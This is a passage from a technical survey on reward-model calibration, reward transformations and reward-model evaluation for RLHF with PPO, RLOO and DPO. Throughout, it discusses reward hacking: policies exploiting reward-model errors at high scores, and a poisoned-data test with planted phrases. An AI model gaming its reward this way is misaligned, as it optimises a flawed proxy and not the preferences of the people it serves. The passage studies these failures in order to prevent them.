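The theory behind PET covers best-of-N sampling and doesn't extend to the PPO result. Choosing the best of 64 samples moves a policy by a KL divergence of at most $\ln 64 - 63/64$, or about 3.2, while the PPO policy ended at 114. During fine-tuning, the reward model had almost certainly never scored responses like those the final policy wrote. PET's success at that divergence is an empirical finding on one small model, and it may not hold for larger policies that search more effectively. The guarantee also weakens quickly as scores become more extreme. For scores between $-R$ and $R$, the bound contains the factor $(1+e^R)^2$, which makes it about 1,600 times looser at $R = 5$ than at $R = 1$.

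### What each method penalises

| Method | What increases the penalty | Stage | How the policy was trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-to-zero | A batch whose average score is far from zero | Reward model training | RLOO |
| InfoRM | Detail about a response in the vector $s$ | Reward model training | PPO |
| InfoRM's distance penalty | A response unlike the SFT policy's in the vector $s$ | PPO | PPO |
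| PET | A high score for the best of 64 SFT samples | Reward model training | PPO |

Suppose annotators tend to prefer well-organised answers, and the reward model has learned to give any numbered list a high score. The sum-to-zero penalty has no effect if high scores for lists and low scores for other responses cancel out. InfoRM discards information that doesn't help predict the labels, but whether a response uses a list does help, so InfoRM may keep it. Its distance penalty takes effect only once the policy writes lists that the SFT policy rarely would. PET lowers the score of a list that scores highest among 64 samples, but only as far as it can while still fitting the preference data, which favour lists. All four methods are better at removing high scores that the data don't support than at correcting a bias in the data. Correcting that bias would require comparisons between good and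 bad answers that both use lists.

Both PPO studies also suggest that developers who adopt one of these methods should retune the KL penalty coefficient β. PET's win rate fell from 40.8% to 36.0% when Xu and colleagues added a KL penalty, and InfoRM's distance penalty beat an ordinary KL penalty with the same reward model on all four base models.

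## Checking calibration and setting the reward scale

PPO uses a reward model's scores as they are, although their zero point is arbitrary and their scale depends on how the model was trained. Before a run, a developer can measure how well the scores agree with people's choices, then decide whether to shift them, rescale them or transform them nonlinearly.

### Three meanings of a calibrated score

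People call reward scores "calibrated" when they have any of three properties:

- Implied preference probabilities match observed rates. Among pairs with a score gap of 1, people prefer the higher-scored response about 73% of the time.
- Scores are comparable across prompts. A 2 on a coding question and a 2 on a request for a poem mean equally good responses.
- Equally good answers get similar scores. An answer doesn't gain a point because someone put its sentences into a list.

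Calibration in the statistical sense means only that predicted probabilities match observed preference rates. A calibrated reward model can still give scores that aren't comparable across prompts, since adding 5 to every score on coding questions leaves the gaps between responses to the same question unchanged. It can also be biased toward lists. Suppose the model predicts a 73% preference for a group of pairs. In half of them, the responses differ only in formatting and people split evenly, while in the other half 96% of people prefer the higher-scored response. The average is 73%, so the predictions look right despite the bias.

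There is little evidence on how reward models score equally good answers. The closest test is in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which measured how much scores changed after reversible formatting changes to responses. The study trained 60 small reward models with five losses, but did not train any policies. With the Bradley-Terry loss, replacing all-or-nothing labels with softer probabilities, using the same probability throughout each data source, reduced the score changes caused by formatting by 4% of the average score gap. It also shrank the gaps between chosen and rejected responses by about 17% and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

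Dividing every score by a constant would shrink both quantities too, so a smaller score change under formatting edits may mean only that all the scores are smaller. Lin and colleagues therefore compare each model with a rescaled copy of its baseline. A simpler check is to divide the average score change under formatting edits by the average gap between chosen and rejected responses, because rescaling doesn't affect that ratio.

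### Measuring calibration on held-out pairs

Checking the implied probabilities takes a set of human-labelled pairs whose prompts were not in the training data.

1. For each pair, subtract the lower score from the higher one and apply the logistic function to the gap $z$. The result, $\sigma(z)$, is the predicted probability that a person prefers the higher-scored response.
2. Sort the pairs into bins by predicted probability.
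3. In each bin, compare the average prediction with the share of pairs in which people did prefer the higher-scored response.
4. Average the absolute differences, weighting each bin by its number of pairs.

The result is the expected calibration error (ECE). With $n_m$ of the $N$ pairs in bin $m$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\,\text{observed}_m - \text{predicted}_m\,\big|.$$

The order of the two responses affects the calibration error. Always using the probability of the response that the annotator chose is an easy mistake to make. The observed rate is then 100% in every bin, and, as *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) points out, only a perfect predictor could reach an error of zero. *RewardUQ* (2026) avoids this by including every pair twice, once in each order, with opposite labels. If the bins are symmetrical around 50%, that gives the same error as putting the higher-scored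 response first.

Here is an invented example with 1,000 pairs in four bins. For simplicity, every pair in a bin has the bin's average gap.

| Score gap | Pairs | Predicted | Observed | Predicted after dividing scores by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 300 | 59.9% | 56% | 55.0% |
| 1.2 | 300 | 76.9% | 64% | 64.6% |
| 2.4 | 250 | 91.7% | 75% | 76.9% |
| 4.0 | 150 | 98.2% | 90% | 88.1% |

This reward model is overconfident in every bin, and its ECE is 10.4 percentage points. Dividing the scores by 2 lowers the ECE to 1.2 points. With so few pairs, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically have an ECE of about 2 points from sampling noise, so the remaining error gives no reason to adjust the scores further.

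The 2 comes from temperature scaling, which fits a single number $T$ by minimising the logistic loss on held-out pairs:

$$\min_T\ -\sum_i \log\sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x_i,y_{i,c})-r(x_i,y_{i,r})}{T}\right)$$

The reward model's weights stay fixed. A temperature above 1 means the gaps were too wide, and a temperature below 1 means they were too narrow. Ideally the developer fits $T$ on some of the held-out pairs and computes the ECE on the rest, although one parameter can't overfit much.

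### What accuracy misses

In the example, people still prefer the higher-scored response in 68% of pairs after the rewards are halved, but the optimal policy changes. With $\beta = 0.2$, an original reward gap of 2.4 multiplies the reference policy's odds of producing the higher-scored response rather than the lower-scored one by about 163,000 before the halving and by about 400 after it. Halving $\beta$ as well restores the original optimal policy.

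Retuning $\beta$ can therefore produce any policy that temperature scaling can. Temperature scaling is still useful because it gives $\beta$ a fixed unit. Suppose a developer has found that $\beta = 0.2$ works well with the reward model above, and then replaces that model with one whose fitted temperature is 1. The new model's reward gaps are half as wide for the same strength of preference, so the search for a new $\beta$ should start at 0.1.

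A low ECE says little by itself. A reward model that gives every response the same score predicts 50% for every pair and is perfectly calibrated when each pair appears in both orders. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* found that adding label noise to UltraFeedback lowered the resulting reward models' calibration error on RewardBench. The likely reason is that flipped labels narrow the score gaps, which offsets overconfidence. In other comparisons the two measures improve together. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports accuracies of 69.6%, 81.0% and 90.9% for three 32-billion-parameter models, with calibration errors of 26.7, 10.6 and 5.2 points. (Those errors concern ratings grouped into bad, normal and good, so they aren't comparable with errors on pairs.)

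A single temperature also can't correct every kind of miscalibration. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes two more flexible methods. Platt scaling fits $\sigma(a\,r+b)$ to quality labels, and isotonic regression fits a rising step function from scores to observed win rates. For score gaps, Platt scaling reduces to a temperature, because swapping the two responses must turn $p$ into $1-p$, which forces $b$ to be zero. If the output of isotonic regression is used as the PPO reward, all responses on the same step get the same reward, so the policy can't learn to prefer the better ones.

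The guide also warns that the right mapping differs between kinds of prompt. A developer with enough labels can fit separate temperatures for, say, coding questions and creative writing. If the temperatures differ much, a single $\beta$ pulls the policy harder on one kind of prompt than people's preferences justify. Dividing each group's scores by its own temperature corrects this without changing how the responses to any prompt are ranked.

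A harder problem is that the policy's responses change during PPO, so a mapping fitted beforehand goes out of date. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared policies' responses with SFT responses at successive points in PPO training. At first, the reward model's implied preference for the policy's response tracked the win rate assigned by another language model, DeepSeek-V3, but the relationship weakened once the implied preference exceeded about 80%. An 80% preference corresponds to a score gap of 1.4, which a PPO run can easily exceed.

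### Offsets between prompts

Temperature scaling can't determine the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores. Sun and colleagues also study training on comparisons between responses to different prompts, which could fix these constants relative to one another. The constants don't change the optimal policy, but they can still affect an actual PPO run in two places.

One way that per-prompt reward offsets affect PPO is through the critic, which has to learn them. Suppose a coding prompt has an offset of +4 and a poetry prompt an offset of −4, while responses to the same prompt differ by about 1. Early in training, the critic predicts 0 for both. The policy writes a coding response that is 1 point worse than usual, which scores 3, and a poem that is 1 point better than usual, which scores −3. PPO then makes the worse response more likely and the better one less likely. Once the critic has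 learned the offsets, it gives the correct advantages of −1 and +1. The early errors cancel when averaged over many samples, because every response to a prompt gets the same offset, so the offsets add noise to the updates but shouldn't push the policy in any consistent direction.

The other is normalisation across a batch. If half the prompts have each offset and the scores for a single prompt have a standard deviation of 1, the whole batch has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+16}$, or about 4.1. Dividing by it shrinks the differences between responses to the same prompt to a quarter of their size. If the code does this before subtracting the KL penalty, these meaningless offsets have the same effect as making $\beta$ four times as large.

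The one direct PPO test suggests that offsets often do little harm when the code doesn't normalise. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) subtracted a reference score for each prompt from the rewards in a helpfulness task, and this alone didn't change the results.

### Centring, standardising and clipping

The simplest adjustment subtracts one constant from every score. Huang and colleagues average the reward model's scores for the human-written reference summaries and set the bias of its output layer so that this average becomes zero. Their results show that the average level of the scores is arbitrary. Across four random seeds, the average validation score of the 2.8-billion-parameter reward model was 0.9 with a standard deviation of 2.4. The spread of the scores varied much less, at 1.4 with a standard deviation of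 0.2.

Centring matters most when some rewards don't come from the reward model. In the same pipeline, a summary without an end-of-text token gets a fixed −1, which is a penalty only if finished summaries score higher. In two examples from Huang and colleagues, their largest reward model scores finished SFT summaries at −3.4 and −4.0, so a policy writing such summaries would get a higher reward by never ending them. Centring on the SFT policy's responses, or setting the penalty below nearly all of their scores, avoids this.

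Dividing by the standard deviation puts reward models on a similar scale without human labels. Huang and colleagues' three sizes of reward model have average spreads between 1.4 and 1.9, so the same $\beta$ of 0.05 is about 40% stronger, relative to the scores, for the size with the smallest spread than for the size with the largest. But the spread depends on which responses a developer scores as well as on the reward model, whereas a fitted temperature relates the scores to people's preferences. Dividing by a constant measured before PPO has a predictable effect, but dividing by a running standard deviation changes the effective $\beta$ during training. If the policy's responses become more alike, it also magnifies the remaining differences in their scores.

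Standardising the reward model's scores changes their weight relative to the KL penalty, whereas standardising the advantages, which already include the penalty, rescales both together and mainly changes the size of the policy's steps. Huang and colleagues always standardise advantages and treat "reward whitening" as optional. Whitening divides the token-level rewards, including the KL penalty, by their standard deviation in each minibatch but doesn't shift their mean. Subtracting a constant from every token's reward would add a penalty or bonus for each extra token and so affect length. With whitening, their policies wrote shorter summaries and had a lower win rate, though whitening made little difference when summaries of similar length were compared.

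Clipping replaces any score beyond a limit with the limit itself. This stops a few extreme scores from dominating the critic's loss, but it erases the ranking among responses beyond the limit. A smooth curve can compress extreme scores while preserving their order.

The next table shows how much extra reward a response earns when its score, measured relative to a reference response, rises by 2 points.

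| Rise in centred score | Raw | Divided by 2 | Clipped to ±2 | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 to −2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.89 | 0.10 |
| −2 to 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.43 | 0.38 |
| 0 to 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

### The log-sigmoid transformation

Wang and colleagues derive the log-sigmoid curve from a definition of what alignment should achieve. They call a response good if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of that is $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$. The policy they want is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by its chance of being good, raised to the power $1/\beta$. The closed-form optimum multiplies each probability by $e^{u/\beta}$, where $u$ is the reward, so the two match if

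$$u(x,y) = \log\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

Suppose two responses would beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. With raw scores and $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the second response relative to the first by 10. With the transformed reward, it multiplies them by 1.01. People would barely notice the difference, and the reward model probably can't measure it. Responses far below the reference still gain almost a full point of transformed reward per point of raw score, so training concentrates on improving the policy's worst answers.

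The same property helps when a developer combines two reward models. Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% of the time on harmlessness, while another does so 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% of the time on harmlessness. Their raw scores add up to the same total, but the transformed scores favour the balanced response by a factor of 1.8, the ratio of $0.9\times0.9$ to $0.45\times0.99$. This calculation assumes that the two judgements are independent given the prompt and response.

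For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set the reference at the 85th percentile of the scores of SFT responses. To estimate it, they sampled 64 responses per prompt and trained models to predict the mean and standard deviation of the scores. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference responses. They then ran PPO for 20,000 steps on a small PaLM 2 model with a range of KL penalties. At every KL divergence, policies trained on transformed rewards had higher win rates than those trained on raw rewards, according to two judges. One judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so it may share some of the first model's errors, but the other was a separate PaLM 2 model that wasn't trained on that data.

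The strength of this experiment is that it compares policies at equal KL divergence, which removes the effect of reward scale. The log-sigmoid without centring did worse than raw rewards. Without centring, each prompt's arbitrary offset determines where the curve begins to flatten, so rewards on some prompts saturate before the policy has improved on them.

### Preference as reward

Fu and colleagues use the probability itself as the reward. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), averages $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$ over ten SFT responses to the same prompt, so every reward lies between 0 and 1. They argue for this shape because large rewards make the critic's task harder and reward hacking occurs at high scores. The curve is steepest at zero, close to where the policy starts, and flattens as the policy's responses score further above the reference responses. Unlike the log-sigmoid, it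 also flattens at very low scores, so the policy gets little training signal to improve a very bad answer.

They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one epoch on about 33,000 UltraFeedback examples. DeepSeek-V3 compared the results with the SFT model's responses.

| Reward given to PPO | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | MT-Bench | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 50.0% | 4.56 | 899 |
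| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 | 2,008 |
| Standardised with running mean and deviation | 0.0% | 1.51 | 3,183 |
| Clipped to one deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 | 3,096 |
| Rescaled to 0–1 with running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 | 1,159 |
| Log-sigmoid, 85th percentile reference | 47.6% | 4.82 | 1,556 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 | 1,207 |

Clipping failed even though it bounds the reward in each batch. Its limits follow the running mean, so they rise with the policy's scores. A penalty in the reward model's training loss also ended at 0.0%.

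These differences are very large, but the raw-score baseline was weak because Fu and colleagues used the same $\beta$, 0.005, for every method, even though the methods produce rewards on very different scales. If raw scores span 20 points, rescaling them to 0–1 has the same effect as raising $\beta$ to 0.1. PAR's slope is 0.25 at zero and about 0.045 at a lead of 3 points, which is like raising $\beta$ for raw scores to 0.02 and 0.11, respectively. In the paper's test with raw scores, increasing $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate. The table shows that PPO needs some constraint, but not how much better PAR is than a well-chosen KL penalty.

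In a second epoch of training, the win rate stayed high with PAR but fell with min-max rescaling. PAR worked about as well with one reference response as with ten, but a sigmoid without centring did much worse. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR hardly improves the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit is that the choice of when to stop training matters less.

In a repeat of the comparison with raw scores on Anthropic's helpfulness data, Gemma2-9B's win rate under PPO fell to zero with raw scores but stayed stable with PAR. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar collapse, while Qwen3-4B improved steadily with either reward. Two of the paper's authors also rated 200 comparisons from a PAR run. One preferred the policy's responses in 70.0% and the other in 71.5%, close to the automatic judge's 68.5%.

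With GRPO, PAR made less difference, and for Qwen3-4B raw scores did slightly better than PAR, at about 84% against 81%. Fu and colleagues take this as evidence that PAR works largely by stabilising the critic, which GRPO lacks. But GRPO's normalisation also removes differences in overall scale, which could explain part of the result. The critic's loss was indeed smaller and steadier with PAR, but the paper's theorem doesn't explain why, because its bound on the variance of the returns is too loose. The bound is $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which comes to a million at the paper's $\gamma$ of 0.999.

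Temperature matters again with both sigmoid curves, because changing $\beta$ can't correct a curve that flattens too early. With a linear reward, doubling $\beta$ is enough to correct gaps that are twice too wide. In the earlier calibration example, a response with a lead of 2.4 would earn 0.92 under PAR, leaving 0.08 to gain, although people prefer such responses only 75% of the time. After temperature scaling, it would earn 0.77. Neither paper reports fitting a temperature before applying its curve.

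### Ranking a score against the reference policy

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses "calibration" in another sense. It replaces a response's score with the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score lower, counting ties as half. A response that scores higher than 80 of 100 samples and ties with none gets 0.8. This removes the offset for each prompt and makes the temperature irrelevant, because increasing transformations of the scores don't change ranks. It also discards the size of the gaps between scores. Two responses at the 60th and 90th percentiles get the same ranks whether people can barely tell them apart or overwhelmingly prefer one.

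Balashankar and colleagues call ordinary reward models miscalibrated because, for ten test prompts, scores plotted against ranks didn't form a straight line. A reward model whose score gaps exactly matched people's log-odds of preferring one response to another would usually fail that test too, because log-odds need not be evenly spread.

In return, $\beta$ has a predictable effect. If ties are negligible, the reference policy's ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, so the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference policy depends only on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the divergence is about 1.3 and the optimal policy beats the reference policy 90% of the time according to the reward model's scores, whichever reward model the developer uses. Estimating the ranks takes 100 extra responses per training prompt, and this only guarantees, with 95% probability, that all estimated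 ranks for a prompt are within 0.14 of the true ones.

On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, training PaLM 2 models with PPO on ranks gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than training on raw scores. On summarisation, it matched the best alternatives. A further transformation of the ranks, designed for policies that will later use best-of-N sampling, improved win rates under that sampling by 3 to 8%.

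Balashankar and colleagues also claim that calibration reduces reward hacking, which they tested with planted phrases. In the training data, they started every preferred response with "Sure" for helpfulness and "Sorry, I can't help you with that" for harmlessness. In the test data, they added the phrases to the responses people had rejected, so a reward model that had learned to reward the phrase would prefer the wrong response. The calibrated reward models were more accurate than the uncalibrated ones.

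The test measured only the reward model's accuracy after the correlation was reversed, and no policy was trained with PPO on the poisoned rewards. The result is also hard to explain, because Balashankar and colleagues prove that their calibration never reverses the order of two responses to the same prompt, so apart from ties it can't turn a wrong choice into a right one. The gain may come from training a separate network on the calibrated scores, but they don't identify the cause. Ranking wouldn't necessarily protect a policy either. If the reward model overrates responses that begin with "Sure" and the reference policy seldom produces them, such a response will rank near the top.

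## Testing a reward model before PPO

Developers usually compare reward models by their accuracy on held-out preference pairs, to predict which will produce the best policy without running PPO on all of them. Although accuracy ignores the size of the score gaps, it weakly predicts PPO results in experiments.

### How well accuracy predicts the policy

The most direct test comes from Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models on the same preference pairs, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct against each one, using PPO without a KL penalty. Each of the ten reward models also served in turn as the gold reward for the other nine, which gives 90 combinations. For each combination, accuracy was agreement with the gold model on pairs from RewardBench, and the outcome was

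$$\frac{\text{gain in gold reward from PPO on the tested model}}{\text{gain in gold reward from PPO on the gold model}}.$$

A value of 1 means that training on the imperfect model cost nothing.

The Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings, was 0.61 between accuracy and this outcome. It was 0.75 with best-of-n sampling from 1,280 responses instead of PPO. Under PPO, the policy trained on the most accurate reward model had an average reciprocal rank of 0.52 among the nine policies, about what it would get by always ranking second.

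These figures are uncertain, because the 90 combinations come from only ten reward models. In an appendix on the KL penalty, Wen and colleagues report the no-penalty setting again, this time with a correlation of 0.48. The correlation was 0.50 at $\beta = 0.01$, 0.67 at 0.05 and 0.63 at 0.10. They suggest that a moderate penalty makes PPO more predictable by keeping the policy closer to its starting point. That is plausible, but the two no-penalty figures differ by 0.13, which is most of the apparent improvement from 0.48 to 0.67.

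The ten reward models also differed only in label noise, whereas real candidates differ in data, size and base model. In further tests with best-of-n sampling, accuracy was a much weaker predictor of outcomes among reward models trained on different amounts of data than among models of different sizes trained on the same data.

Accuracy would be enough if a reward model's errors were pure noise. Suppose each score is the gold reward plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed across responses. Wen and colleagues solve this case numerically, but it has a simple closed form. If accuracy on random pairs is $a$, the share of any gain in score that is a real gain in gold reward is

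$$d = \sin^2\!\big(\pi(a - \tfrac12)\big).$$

If the reward model is 65% accurate, about a fifth of the gain in its score is real. That share rises to half at 75% accuracy and to 90% at 90% accuracy. Under this assumption, the gold reward never falls as the score rises, so reward hacking only slows progress.

Their best-of-n results don't fit this pattern. As n increased, the gold reward hardly dropped with one gold model but fell noticeably with another for nearly every reward model tested, even though accuracy was similar in both cases. A drop means that the reward model's errors are concentrated among the highest-scoring responses, which random test pairs seldom include.

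### The accuracy paradox

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, October 2024) found that the best policies came from reward models of moderate accuracy. The study used PPO to train three sizes of T5, a family of older, much smaller language models, to answer factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness, and the finding held for all three. The reward models were checkpoints of Longformer, a text encoder, saved after between 2 and 5,730 training steps.

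The result is weak evidence that high accuracy does harm. The most accurate reward models reached only 69% on relevance, 77% on factuality and 70% on completeness, and the models that judged the finished policies were no more accurate. Moderately accurate checkpoints also outnumber the single most accurate one, so if runs are noisy, the best policy will usually come from a moderately accurate checkpoint. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that using one dataset, one reward model architecture and small policies limits how far the finding generalizes.

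They also compared the reward models' scores during training. Scores from the reward model that produced the best policy varied more than those from the most accurate one for relevance and completeness, but less for factuality. Later work defined the spread of the scores precisely.

### Which comparisons to test on

Accuracy depends on the pairs in the test as well as on the reward model. Wen and colleagues sampled many responses to each prompt, ranked them by gold reward and built test sets from different parts of the ranking. Accuracy predicted PPO results best when the better response came from near the top and the worse one from the middle. For best-of-n sampling, pairs of middling and poor responses predicted results best. They attribute the difference to PPO's stronger optimisation, which moves the policy into the region of high gold reward, where the reward model must distinguish good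 responses from very good ones. A test set made by deliberately damaging good responses mostly measures the easier task of distinguishing good responses from damaged ones.

Evidence is mixed on whether the test responses should be on-policy, even though PPO only scores responses from the policy. Under PPO, test responses from the policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gave a correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.53 to 0.60 for responses from three other models and 0.61 for RewardBench's original mixture. The standard deviation across repeated samples was about 0.05. Under best-of-n sampling, the policy's own responses were the least predictive.

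As Wen and colleagues replaced more of the test prompts with rewritten ones, the rank correlation under PPO kept falling. Testing on the same category of prompts did not help. Accuracy on mathematics pairs had a correlation of only 0.15 with PPO's outcome on mathematics prompts, compared with 0.61 under best-of-n, probably because PPO updates the same parameters for every kind of prompt. Scoring five responses per prompt instead of two raised the overall correlation from 0.64 to 0.67, but for a fixed number of human comparisons, the extra responses gave no clear advantage under PPO. Calibration error is useful for setting the scale, but its correlation with the outcome was only 0.06.

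All of these results rely on a gold model. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human votes instead. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with nine public reward models and put the resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two anonymous responses. After 12,190 votes, the policies' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, and the original model's rating was 1178. The resulting benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, contains the measurements they compared with these ratings.

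Accuracy on human preference pairs best predicted the ratings, with a correlation of 0.77. Using each reward model's accuracy on its weakest category of prompt, instead of its average, raised the correlation to 0.80. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings, but all nine reward models had been picked partly for scoring well on RewardBench, which narrows the range of their scores.

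The training algorithm was DPO. For each prompt, the reward model ranked 16 responses, and the policy learned to prefer the top one to another drawn at random from the ranking. Any two reward models with the same ranking would have produced the same training data, whatever the size of their scores. Accuracy also depends only on ranking, so it should predict results better here than under PPO, where the size of the scores matters too. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may require different qualities in a reward model.

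### Reward variance

PPO learns from differences in score among the responses that the policy actually writes. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure these differences with the reward variance. For a prompt $x$, with $\bar r(x)$ the policy's average score on it,

$$\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r(x))^2\big] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big].$$

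The second form is half the average squared score gap between two independent samples.

Here is an invented prompt with four possible responses and two reward models.

| Response | Probability under the policy | Score from model X | Score from model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (poor) | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| B (mediocre) | 0.49 | 1 | 1.9 |
| C (good) | 0.49 | 3 | 2.1 |
| D (excellent) | 0.01 | 4 | 4 |
| Reward variance | | 1.06 | 0.09 |

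The two reward models rank the responses identically, their scores both range from 0 to 4, and the policy's average score is 2 under each. But C's advantage, meaning its score minus that average, is 1 under X and only 0.1 under Y. If the policy has one adjustable parameter per response, the policy gradient changes that parameter in proportion to the response's probability times its advantage. For C that product is 0.49 under X and 0.049 under Y. For D it is only 0.02 under both, because the policy hardly ever writes D.

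The general argument starts from the gradient of the expected score:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(r-\bar r)\,\nabla\log\pi\big], \qquad \big\|\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]\big\| \le \sqrt{\text{Var}_\pi[r]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\pi\|\nabla\log\pi\|^2}.$$

The inequality follows from Cauchy-Schwarz. Its second factor depends only on the policy, so the gradient goes to zero as the reward variance does. The KL penalty adds no gradient at the start of training either, because it is at its minimum when the policy equals the reference policy.

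A small gradient at the start could still grow quickly once the policy moves. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that the higher derivatives of the objective are small as well. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward on a prompt by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r(x,y)]\Big)^{-1/3},$$

where the average runs over the training prompts. This holds for the gold reward as well as for the score in training. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long. Going from X to Y makes it 2.3 times as long. It is only a lower bound, and it assumes exact gradients and very small steps. *MMR1* (2025), a paper on reasoning about images and text, proves a result in the other direction for REINFORCE: the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to its reward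 variance.

So a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily slowly, while a very inaccurate one can train it fast if it scores some good response well above the others. It also follows that no reward model is best for every policy. Suppose another starting policy gives A and D a probability of 0.49 each, and B and C 0.01 each. The reward variance is then about 3.9 under both X and Y, and Y trains this policy about as fast as X. Razin and colleagues prove a stronger version with two reward models and two families of policies. Each model trains a different family quickly and the other arbitrarily slowly, even though all the policies start with the same expected gold reward.

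Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, so the variance is meaningful only when the scores are on a common scale. Multiplication is also a poor remedy for low variance. Scaling Y up by 10 separates B from C by 2 points, but it also puts D 19 points above C, so one mistaken high score on a rare response would dominate the optimal policy. Scaling also amplifies the noise in estimates of a weak gradient.

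PPO code that standardises advantages does some of this scaling automatically. If the variance is low on every prompt, standardising restores the size of the updates but also magnifies the critic's errors. If the variance is low on only some prompts, those prompts still have little influence, because the whole batch is divided by one number. The theorem doesn't cover standardised advantages, and the accompanying experiments didn't use PPO.

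### What the RLOO experiments found

Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM as the gold reward and trained Pythia-2.8B with RLOO because it needs less compute than PPO. They trained five reward models on the same prompts but varied the share of prompts whose comparisons used the starting policy's own responses. The remaining prompts kept UltraFeedback's responses from other models. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the policy's training prompts. This preserves the ranking of responses to each prompt but removes nearly all the signal from the prompts in that half.

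| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one epoch, the Pearson correlation with the gain in gold reward was 0.83 for reward variance, −0.28 for on-policy accuracy and −0.51 for off-policy accuracy. The average of reward variance and the accuracy figures had a correlation of 0.94. For the first couple of epochs, one of the trained reward models raised the gold reward faster than unshrunk ArmoRM did.

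The contrast between 0.83 and −0.28 depends on the sixth model. Reward variance and on-policy accuracy rank the five trained models in the same order, with a correlation above 0.99, so those five can't show which of the two matters. The sixth model was built to separate them, and training with it was bound to be slow because the policy could learn almost nothing from half of its prompts. The experiment shows that accuracy is not sufficient, but it is much weaker evidence that variance is the better guide to choosing among ordinary reward models.

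Razin and colleagues divided each model's scores by their standard deviation across 5,000 responses, ten to each of 500 prompts. This scaling makes the total variance 1, so a reward variance of 0.314 means that about 31% of the variance is between responses to the same prompt and 69% is between prompts. A reward model with large arbitrary offsets between prompts therefore gets a low reward variance.

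Their repeats with Pythia-1B gave weaker results. The table lists correlations with the gain in gold reward after one epoch.

| Experiment | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Variance and accuracy averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold model | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, scores scaled by the spread within prompts | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
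| Pythia-1B, SFT on the reward models' data | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

Variance alone is a modest predictor in the four repeats, while the average of variance and accuracy predicts well in three of them. In the remaining repeat, the five trained reward models had nearly equal variances, so variance barely distinguished them.

One epoch is also early to measure, because over longer runs the gold reward levelled off sooner under the trained reward models than under ArmoRM, and in some cases could fall. Reward variance affects how fast a policy changes, but whether those changes improve it depends on the reward model's accuracy. Reward models with high off-policy but low on-policy accuracy trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. Policies trained with more accurate models usually reached a given gold reward with a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy.

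A second experiment used four public reward models, again with RLOO. The table gives the gain in gold reward after two epochs.

| Reward model | RewardBench score | Pythia-1B, SFT | Llama-3.2-1B, SFT | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 90.9 | 0.148 | 0.278 | 0.124 |
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 88.4 | 0.176 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 74.5 | 0.173 | 0.320 | 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 65.4 | 0.108 | 0.274 | 0.101 |

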